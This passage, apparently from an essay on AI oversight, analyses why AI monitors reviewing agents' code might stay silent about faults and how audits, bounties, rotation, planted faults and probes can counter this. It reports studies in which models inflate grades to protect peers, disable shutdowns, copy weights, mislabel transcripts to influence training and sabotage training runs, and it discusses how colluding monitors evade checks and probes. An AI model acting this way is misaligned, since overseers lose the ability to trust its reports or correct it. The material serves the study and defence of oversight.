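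The company could use planted faults only to measure how well such a monitor works, and keep the results out of its training. It would still learn when a monitor has stopped reading or reporting, and could replace it. But if the company chose every replacement by its score on the same planted faults, it would gradually select for monitors that recognise them, so it needs to set aside some planted faults that it doesn't use to choose replacements.

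## Lenient verdicts and cooperation that need no threat of punishment

Rewards and penalties can influence a monitor only if it has noticed a fault and has a reason to hide it. Monitors can fail together even when none of them fears retaliation or earns anything by staying silent. They may judge their own work too leniently, protect another agent, or make the same mistakes. Copies of one model might stay silent together in a single round because each can predict the other. In these cases the critical discount factor is a poor guide, and many of the measures that raise it do little.

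### Monitors that review their own work

The easiest way to get code reviewed is to ask the agent that has just written it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a model more lenient, using ten models and several tasks. In one task, a model wrote a fix for a software problem and rated its correctness in one of three settings. Official tests showed which fixes worked.

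| Where the model rated its fix | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, as material from the user | 0.99 |
| In its next turn, after submitting the fix | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the fix | 0.89 |

When a model rated its fix in the same response that produced it, it ranked a faulty fix above a working one in about 11% of pairs, compared with 1% in a new conversation. Guessing would get half the pairs wrong. The extra errors came mainly from higher ratings for faulty fixes. In another test, models were up to five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after reading malicious instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked the document.

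Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt credited the model, another model or nobody. The bias appeared when the code was placed where the model's own output would be in the conversation, and in the coding tasks it was much weaker if another model had written the code. Deliberate loyalty to copies of itself is therefore an unlikely explanation, since a loyal model would presumably give higher ratings when told the code was its own.

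Khullar and colleagues conclude that failures resembling collusion are not decisive evidence of scheming. Their remedy for this bias is to move the work into a new context, and a fresh copy of the same model is enough. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably help.

Tests with planted faults could miss the problem entirely, because a monitor may catch nearly all the faults it did not write and still overlook its own. If a company has to let agents review their own work, it should measure their accuracy on faults they introduced themselves earlier in the same conversation. The experiments used short exchanges, so it is unclear how strong the bias is after hours of work.

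### Monitors that protect another agent

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models routine tasks that affected another AI agent. In one task, a model graded the other agent's work, knowing that a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. The work was bad enough that an honest grade would trigger the shutdown. The model also learned from a file or its memory how well the two had cooperated before.

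All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, behaved well only when they thought someone was watching, or copied its weights to another server. They protected agents that had been cooperative more often, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

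A replication later in 2026 used five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also included a test of four models in which the other agent was replaced with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. Reluctance to harm a colleague therefore explains the behavior better than solidarity among AI systems does, though neither study established the cause.

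More reasoning led to more protection in Gemini 3 Flash, but to less in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. Confusion does not seem to explain the misbehavior, since in 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead.

Suppose a monitor behaves as if the other agent's survival were worth w points to it. If one report would lead to a shutdown, the monitor will stay silent whenever w is larger than the bounty, even in a single round and without a deal. Adding monitors with the same preference does not help, because w counts in full for each of them, whereas they would have to split a bonus.

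Keeping the monitor from learning what its verdict will lead to should help. The company can ask it only whether the code has a fault, and let someone else decide what happens to the agent. Rotation and separate memories also help, since models protected familiar, cooperative agents more. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), in which the researchers discuss their results, warns that lasting memory could strengthen this effect as agents build relationships. Most code reviews do not decide whether an agent survives, so these rates probably overstate the problem for everyday monitoring.

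### Monitors that care how their verdicts are used

A monitor may also distort its verdict to protect a principle. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, an Anthropic report, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which an AI agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The agent objected either to experiments meant to distress AI systems or to work on mass surveillance. The judges had to say only whether the agent had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

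Lynch and colleagues told the judges that transcripts with this label would train future models not to refuse. In another version, they reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label, "compliant", would discourage refusals. They also tried a stricter definition of compliance and, separately, an explicit option to decline. The table shows how often two judges gave the wrong label, out of 90 attempts each.

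| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label would discourage refusals | 86% | 74% |
| Wrong label would discourage refusals | 17% | 3% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition | 7% | 7% |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4% | 17% |

The transcripts and the correct label were the same throughout, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference between the first two rows. Some judges wrote that they were choosing the label for its effect on training. The stated consequence also affected labels when models carried out a whole audit first. Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its audits and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven of ten, but neither mislabelled any when the consequence was reversed.

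Some of the low figures in the last two rows reflect missing labels rather than honest ones. Under the stricter definition, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92% of the time, but Mythos Preview mostly gave no valid label, usually because it refused. When given the option to decline, the Claude judges mostly declined and never gave the correct label. A refusal is much better than a false verdict, provided the company sends every refusal to a person instead of treating it as a pass.

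Under the first condition, judges from other developers gave the wrong label far less often, with rates of 11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that monitors with different values are less likely to distort the same verdicts. It does not show that the other models are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to hold.

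Two models with the same objection could therefore defeat oversight without communicating. Lynch and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent sabotages research it objects to and a judge that shares the objection does not report the sabotage. They observed the two behaviours separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated training run in 11 of 20 attempts, but the judges that mislabelled most were Claude models, and nobody has yet tested the two behaviours together.

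Precise definitions and an option to decline help prevent lenient verdicts. Not mentioning the consequence helps only somewhat, since Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 28% of the time when the consequence was left out. Larger bounties might outweigh a monitor's principles, but Lynch and colleagues did not test this.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Monitors cannot report a fault that none of them recognises, even if they would gain by reporting it. Hall and Thompson tested five AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on agent transcripts that METR had collected. Every auditor caught an easy case, in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that scored its work so that the work always passed. Even the best auditor missed some trickier cases, so Hall and Thompson consider such auditors very useful for estimating how common misconduct is,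 but unsuitable when catching nearly every case is important.

A second auditor helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so researchers need a measure of similarity that allows for this. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. If their results actually match in 91% of cases, their similarity is

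(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the models are always right and wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* so that it distinguishes between different wrong answers to the same question and uses the probability a model gives to each answer instead of only its first choice.

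Nine models then judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike.

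In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, which was how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models did so about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models that shared a developer or a basic design were more likely to agree. Accurate models also tended to choose the same wrong answers, even when they shared neither.

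Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. If n monitors have an average error correlation of ρ, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For Kohli's panel this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges can never raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. With independent errors, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%.

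The table applies the same correlation to monitors that each miss 20% of faults.

| Monitors | Effective number | All miss a fault, independent errors | All miss a fault, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 4% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.16% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

The values in the last column depend on an assumption about how faults vary in difficulty, because the average correlation alone does not determine them for more than two monitors. I used the beta distribution, a standard choice. For Kohli's nine judges, the same method predicts that all nine would be wrong on 4.7% of items, close to the actual 5.1%. The correlation for faults in code could be higher or lower.

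Shared errors also make collusion harder to prove. Four monitors would all miss a planted fault by accident about once in 21 times, compared with once in 600 if their errors were independent. Before accusing its monitors of collusion, a company should measure how often the same group misses the same faults when the monitors have nothing to gain from silence.

Using models from different developers helps less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept one at the rate

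p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two monitors each pass 20% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of faults get past both. Replacing one monitor with a less similar one might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the share that gets past both to 8.2%. A replacement that left the correlation at 0.36 but passed only 15% of faults would do slightly more, lowering that share to 8.1%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate of shared error rose slightly.

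They also propose a check that works without knowing the correct answers. The company asks each monitor about a claim and its opposite, in separate questions. If two monitors each accept both that a function checks a user's permissions and that it doesn't, they must share at least one error. The check misses cases where both monitors consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Bounties, rotation and secrecy do almost nothing against shared errors. More accurate monitors help, as do methods that make different mistakes from the monitors, such as running the code or using a conventional scanner.

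### Programs that can predict one another

The folk theorem needs repeated meetings because a player can respond only to what others have already done. If players can read one another's programs, they can respond before anyone acts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes games in which each player submits a program, the programs read one another's code, and each program then chooses an action.

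Suppose two monitors with S = B = 4 meet only once, and each runs a program that stays silent if the other's program is identical and reports otherwise. Both stay silent and earn 2 points each. If one switched to a program that reported, the other would detect the difference and report too, so the first would lose its 2 points without collecting the bounty for a lone report. Neither can gain by switching, however patient or impatient it is. Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs of this kind can sustain, in a single round, essentially the same range of outcomes that the folk theorem gives for repeated games.

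This arrangement is fragile, because even a trivial difference between the programs makes both report. A sturdier program stays silent without looking with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs simulate each other until one simulation stays silent without looking, and then each program copies that silence. A monitor that always reported would find this partner silent only one time in ten, and would average 0.4 points instead of 2.

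Cooper and colleagues compare this to a repeated game inside the programs' calculations, which in this example has a 90% chance of continuing after each step. A company can control how often its monitors meet, but not how long this simulated game lasts. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups because each program has to simulate several others, which simulate several more. Cooper and colleagues solve this problem with a random sequence that all the programs can see.

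Language models cannot read one another's weights in this way, but copies of one model may not need to. Two copies that receive the same input and run without randomness give the same verdict, so neither can earn the bounty for reporting alone. An imperfect match could also be enough to sustain silence. Suppose a monitor expects its partner to match its choice with probability c. Silence then earns 2c points on average and reporting earns 4(1 − c), so silence earns more if c is above two thirds. This calculation assumes that the monitor treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's, and decision theorists disagree about whether a rational player should.

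The company can remove the attraction of silence by rewarding correct reports even when several monitors make them. If each of the two monitors earns more than 2 points for any correct report, they do better when both report than when both stay silent. Being able to predict each other then gives them no reason to prefer silence. Giving the monitors different instructions, or secret bounties that vary between them, would also make copies less certain of one another's choices.

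### Whether more capable monitors would collude anyway

A company can offer monitors more than they would gain by colluding only if it controls the things they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think the company would not have that control. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the plan to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children offer treasure to anyone who exposes a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the treasure for themselves.

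Their argument depends on the stakes. Misaligned systems that helped people build an aligned superintelligence would lose their last chance to control the future, so they would search especially hard for a way to cooperate with one another. Suppose eight monitors could seize a prize worth 100 times the bounty to each of them, but only if all eight stayed silent. A monitor would do better to stay silent if it thought each of the others had at least a 52% chance of doing so. If the prize were worth only a quarter more than the bounty, that chance would have to be at least 97%. A large enough prize therefore makes silence worthwhile despite much of the doubt that would otherwise keep a large group from colluding.

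*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion, and a 2025 article, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates the case. Drexler argues that people can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent question-answering systems, by avoiding the conditions that help it. They would use many systems with different histories, information and aims, restrict communication among them, and give each system separate tasks with no memory of earlier ones. Any one critic could then expose a deception. Drexler adds that developers often have practical reasons to build systems this way anyway.

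Much of the evidence on repeated games supports this list. Groups of four or more people rarely colluded without talking, and Cahyono's pairs stopped colluding when they lost their memories and the reward. But giving monitors separate, single tasks does not rule out cooperation between copies that predict one another. Kohli's nine models from seven families also show that systems can look diverse and still fail together. Drexler's idea of diversity includes opposing aims and different information as well as different developers, but a company would still have to measure how differently its monitors fail.

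The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents complicates both sides' arguments. The agents organised themselves despite their narrow tasks and OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion of clever arrangements. But they also had similar goals and talked freely, conditions Drexler warns against.

The two sides differ most over what a capable monitor would be like. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether any monitor could be clever enough to see through the agents' tricks and still simple enough not to betray its principal. Drexler thinks one could, because a system can be very good at a bounded task without having long-term plans of its own. If Drexler is right, the monitors would have no use for the prize in the example, but otherwise no bounty a company could offer would match it.

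Current experiments cannot settle this, because none has offered monitors anything like that prize. For today's monitors and ordinary faults, Drexler's conditions are a sensible design, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that all the monitors would collude despite them. The case for relying on these conditions weakens as monitors become more capable and have more to gain from the principal's failure. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask what people would do after catching an AI cheating. A true report protects the principal only if the principal is still able and willing to stop the agent.

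## Choosing a combination of levers and testing it

Audits, bounties, rotation and secrecy each make joint silence harder to sustain, and a company can use several at once. Each makes the others more effective, so a combination of mild measures can cost much less than one extreme measure. But some levers also interfere with each other.

### How levers reinforce one another

With four monitors, S = B = 4 and a discount factor of 0.95, continued silence is worth 20 points to each monitor if there is no audit, five times the bounty. An audit that exposes them in 10% of rounds, with a fine of 4, cuts this to 4.1 points and raises the critical discount factor from 0.75 to 0.94, so the monitors can only just sustain collusion. If the group also has a 0.6% chance of breaking up after each round, their effective discount factor falls below the critical value and they can no longer sustain it.

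The table shows how far the company would have to push one other lever to end the silence.

| Other lever | Without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group breaks up each round | 21% | 0.6% |
| Bounty | Just over 20 points | 4.2 points |
| Delay before monitors see one another's reports | 6 rounds | 2 rounds |
| Number of monitors | 21 | 5 |

The audit contributes most to ending the silence here, and an audit rate of 10.3% would end it without the other levers. A company should not aim this close to the threshold, because it does not know its monitors' discount factor. If that were 0.99 instead of 0.95, ending the silence would require a 4.6% chance of the group breaking up. A 6% chance is enough however patient the monitors are, but without the audit the chance would have to be 25%.

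### Where levers conflict

Monitors have to read the background again after each rotation. In the earlier example of monitors that need 200,000 tokens of background, a 25% chance of breaking up each round would make them read six times as much text as the batches contain. At 6%, they would read 2.2 times as much. The audit makes frequent rotation unnecessary, and the reading this saves helps offset the resources the audit uses.

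It also keeps the bounty low, which matters because large bounties encourage false alarms. In the planted-fault example, raising the bounty from 4 to 20 points and changing nothing else would make a batch worth flagging above a 4% chance of a planted fault instead of 11%.

Hiding verdicts stops monitors from correcting one another as well as from punishing one another. After the reward stopped, the colluders that Cahyono paired with honest newcomers accepted unverified work less often than they did beside their old partners. GPT-6-Luna accepted it 73% of the time instead of 88%, and Gemini 56% instead of 100%. Something about working with an honest colleague evidently helped, and monitors that never see one another's work would lose that benefit. The company could partly make up for this by regularly giving all its monitors the same worked examples from other code, with the correct verdicts.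 These would make lenient monitors stricter without revealing who had reported what.

Limits on communication can even cause the problem, as the 200-character limit did in Cahyono's experiment. A company that restricts messages between monitors should first check that each monitor can still get all the evidence its instructions require.

### A combination that worked on people

The best field evidence for a combination of levers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many measurements. No audit firm could audit the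 same plant more than three years in a row, but this rotation had not made the audits honest, presumably because the plant also chose the next auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new system together with the regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and they randomly chose 233 of them for a system with four parts:

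1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings they would cover.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

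The back-checks showed that auditors at plants under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings, across all pollutants, as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, the auditors reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit.

Under the new system, such false reports were about 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors.

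The plants responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the difference in average emissions also comes from a few plants under the old system with very high readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations.

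The experiment does not show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and thought that some would not work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay an auditor on top of the flat fee. And if the fee did not cover the cost of an audit, random assignment would not ensure that auditors took the measurements.

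Reported pollution had been falling at the plants under the new system, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the fourth part, pay for accuracy, began. This suggests that the pay made reports more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

The experiment is about auditors who favour the plants they audit, so it provides little evidence about monitors that protect one another. A company can still copy most of the system. The team whose agent is under review should not choose the monitor or influence its reward, and someone outside the group should recheck a random sample of verdicts. Paying for accuracy also avoids a weakness of bounties, since an auditor in Gujarat gained nothing by exaggerating pollution. It differs from rewarding monitors for agreeing with their colleagues, because the back-checkers never worked alongside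 the auditors.

### What supports each lever

No experiment on AI systems has tested a comparable package, so a company has to base its choice on evidence about separate levers. Cahyono cites two more results. In one, agents controlling simulated robots colluded less when they would lose a deposit if caught. In the other, monitoring combined with limits on messages reduced coordination among sellers in an auction.

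| Lever | Effect in theory | Evidence from people | Evidence from AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More monitors | Smaller shares of a fixed gain, more doubt about the others | Strong if they cannot talk, weak if they can | Five sellers colluded less than two, but three colluded more | More reading |
| Hidden or delayed verdicts | Punishment comes late or never | One episode in which publishing concrete prices raised them | Prices fell when one seller could not see the other's past prices | Less mutual correction |
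| No private messages | Harder to agree on silence | Strong; chat let even groups of eight collude | Mixed; a private channel changed what agents wrote more than what they did | Evidence may not get through |
| Rotation and cleared memory | Lower effective discount factor | Two thirds fewer manipulated decisions in a bribery experiment | Wiping both memories ended collusion once the reward had stopped; replacing one agent often failed while it continued | Lost context |
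| Different models | Unequal incentives, fewer shared errors | No direct test | Little reliable effect on collusion | Some monitors may be weaker |
| Bounties and pay for accuracy | Reporting becomes worth more | Suggestive evidence from Gujarat | No direct test on colluding monitors | False alarms |
| Audits, planted faults and fines | Silence is worth less and ends sooner | Back-checks were part of the package in Gujarat | Mixed; penalties barely affected two of three models, but deposits helped | Checking, and keeping the tests secret |
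| Amnesty | Confessing becomes safer | Usually fewer cartels | No direct test | Colluders may exploit it |

The evidence from people is generally better than the evidence from AI, but it may not apply to AI monitors. A company should therefore treat any combination it picks from this table as a guess and test it on its own monitors.

### Testing levers from a saved state

Software makes a kind of test possible that Duflo and colleagues could not run. A company can save a group of monitors at one moment and restart it as often as it likes, as Cahyono did with colluding pairs:

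1. Let the monitors work until planted faults show that they are staying silent, then save their contexts, notes and shared records.
2. Restart several copies of the group. Leave one unchanged, and change one lever in each of the others.
3. Give every copy the same batches in the same order.
4. Compare each changed copy with the unchanged copy from the same saved state.

This removes most of the differences between groups that would otherwise blur the results. The company still needs several saved states, because a change may work on one group and fail on another. With 15 saved states, a lever that had no effect would have a 3.5% chance of shifting 12 or more in the same direction. The company should also test each lever on new groups, since a measure that prevents collusion may not end collusion that has already begun, and vice versa.

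A company that tests levers only one at a time may conclude that none works and miss a combination that does. For example, suppose the four monitors face three mild measures: a 5% chance of exposure with a fine of 4 points, a bounty of 6 points, and a 5% chance that the group breaks up each round. With all three, continued silence is worth 5.6 points, less than the bounty, so the monitors report. With any one or two of the measures, they still do better by staying silent.

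It can avoid this mistake by starting with all three levers and removing one at a time. Three levers have only eight combinations, so testing each one from 15 saved states would take 120 runs. Testing them all would show which parts of the package matter, which the Gujarat experiment could not show.

### Checking real verdicts

Planted faults test monitors only on problems the company already knows about. To test them on real faults, the company can give a random sample of cleared batches to other monitors, as the colleges in Gujarat repeated readings. The second group should have no history with the first and should not know that the batches have been cleared. If it often finds faults that a human then confirms, the first group is either missing them or hiding them. A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the first group will miss the same faults, so a different model or a person should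 do some of the rechecking.

Checks can also change the behavior they measure. Late in the Gujarat experiment, the researchers back-checked some plants under the old system for the first time. Auditors who had recently had such a check then reported more accurately at other plants under that system. This effect is useful in daily operation, but a company that wants to know how its monitors behave unobserved has to keep some checks secret from them.

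### How many planted faults are enough

If monitors never missed a fault by accident, a single miss would reveal collusion, and a group that hid 10% of faults would have a 95% chance of missing at least one of 29 planted faults. By the same arithmetic, a clean record does not show that the true failure rate is zero. Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna pairs accepted none of 45 faulty pieces of work once they could send each other complete logs. If the 45 cases were independent, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. But the cases came from only 15 pairs, with three cases each, and if each pair always behaved the same way, the rate could be as high as 18%.

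Honest monitors do miss faults, so the company has to look for more misses than accidents would produce. Let a be the share of faults that honest monitors all miss and s the share that colluding monitors hide. Colluders then all miss a share of

a + s(1 − a).

The table gives the number of planted faults a test needs to catch collusion 90% of the time while accusing honest monitors at most about 1% of the time. It uses the earlier estimates for monitors that each miss 20% of faults.

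| Share of faults hidden (s) | One monitor (a = 20%) | Four monitors with correlated errors (a = 4.8%) | Four monitors with independent errors (a = 0.16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 100 | 37 | 18 |
| 10% | 370 | 115 | 37 |
| 5% | 1,400 | 360 | 75 |

The middle column of results is the most realistic for a group. With 37 planted faults, for example, the company would suspect collusion if all four monitors missed at least six. If it had to measure the accidental rate on a comparison group at the same time, it would need nearly 90 planted faults for each group.

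If a company plants one fault in every ten batches, it needs 370 batches to plant 37 faults. A group of monitors that stays together for 17 batches on average will see fewer than two of them. A company that rotates its monitors therefore has to combine results from many groups, and it can estimate how often its monitors collude before it can identify which ones do.

Instead of waiting for all 37 results, the company may want to look after each one. Repeated looks normally produce more false accusations, because an honest group has more chances to have an unlucky run. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, describe a standard solution. Applied to the case in which monitors hide 20% of faults, it works like this:

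1. The group starts with a score of 1.
2. Each time all four monitors miss a planted fault, the company multiplies the score by about 5, because this is five times as likely if they are colluding.
3. Each time at least one reports the fault, the company multiplies the score by 0.8.
4. The company accuses the group only if the score reaches 100.

An honest group has at most about a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the company looks. A group that hides a fifth of faults would reach it after roughly 25 planted faults on average, although an unlucky test could take much longer. The guarantee depends on the company knowing the accidental rate and on the results being independent.

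### Screens for suspicious patterns

Competition authorities also look for cartels by running statistical screens on ordinary market data. They look for patterns that are hard to explain if firms are competing, such as prices that stay flat while costs change, or bids that move together more than shared costs can explain. Screens cost little because they use existing records.

Such a screen would have detected the pollution readings bunched just below the legal limit. Monitors that give suspicion scores might produce a similar pattern. If a score of 50 triggers a human review, an unusual number of scores between 40 and 49 deserves attention. Other signs could include monitors that all report less often the longer they work together, or whose verdicts agree more often when a bonus is at stake.

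Each of these patterns can have an innocent cause. In Gujarat, plants might have cut their pollution just enough to comply, and only the back-checks ruled this out. Running many screens also produces alarms by chance. If a company runs 20 independent screens, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest group has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. An alarm is therefore a good reason to plant more faults in a group's batches, but not to retrain or replace its members.

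### Looking for collusion inside the model

A company that runs its own models can also examine their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in activations. Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committees in which two agents had instructions to collude, then combined the scores of all the agents in a group. One of their methods checks whether a few agents score differently from the rest.

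The researchers tested the probes on very different tasks. In blackjack, one agent counted cards and signalled to a teammate through innocent-looking table talk. The best method for each of four open models separated colluding games from honest ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Monitors that only read the conversation did far worse. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behavior. The probes transferred only partly to cases where agents colluded without being told to.

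Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that much of this success comes from how researchers test the probes. Their study simulated thousands of discussions in which groups of three to eight agents debated a choice for four rounds and then voted. In some groups, one or more agents had secret instructions to push the wrong option. The study identifies three pitfalls.

Scoring a discussion after the vote can overstate how well a monitor would do before it. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the wrong option scored 0.99, but it can't work before the vote because there are no votes to check. Language models acting as judges scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 when they had to decide before it.

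A probe may also detect the instruction to collude instead of the decision to do so. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe built like those of Rose and colleagues could not distinguish colluders from refusers, scoring 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published method, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Their own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was reading.

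The remaining pitfall is that comparisons with monitors that read only the conversation can mislead. These monitors looked weak mainly because the conversation contained little evidence. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public before the vote. Even the best possible monitor of the agents' public positions would have caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

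The decision whether to collude seems to leave some trace inside the model. When Mohsin and Rahman gave all the agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to follow it, a probe trained on their choices could still tell colluders from refusers in the main experiment after the instruction was gone, with a score of 0.73. Their most sensitive version of this probe caught 45% of attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate. If one group in a hundred colluded, fewer than a third of the groups it flagged would be colluding. Checking such a low false-alarm rate also takes many honest examples. The main test had 1,900, which allowed 19 false alarms, while a test with 100 would allow only one.

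Agents may learn to avoid probes too. When the researchers told colluders that something was reading their internal state and asked them to evade it, the strongest probe caught 55% of attempts, down from 87%.

Silent monitors are a harder case than any of these, because usually nobody has told them to collude. Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on Shi and colleagues' game, and it did no better than guessing. A simple program that counted words scored 0.89, because those agents openly discussed what they were doing. Probes look more useful for finding a monitor that received hidden instructions from an attacker or acquired a collusive goal in training. They also require access to the model's activations, which a company that rents its monitors from another developer usually lacks.

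A company training a probe to detect when monitors knowingly withhold a fault should compare monitors that reported a fault with monitors that were shown the same fault under the same instructions but did not report it. It also has to confirm that the silent monitors recognised the fault, for instance by asking fresh copies that have nothing to gain from hiding it. Otherwise the probe may learn only which faults are hard to find.
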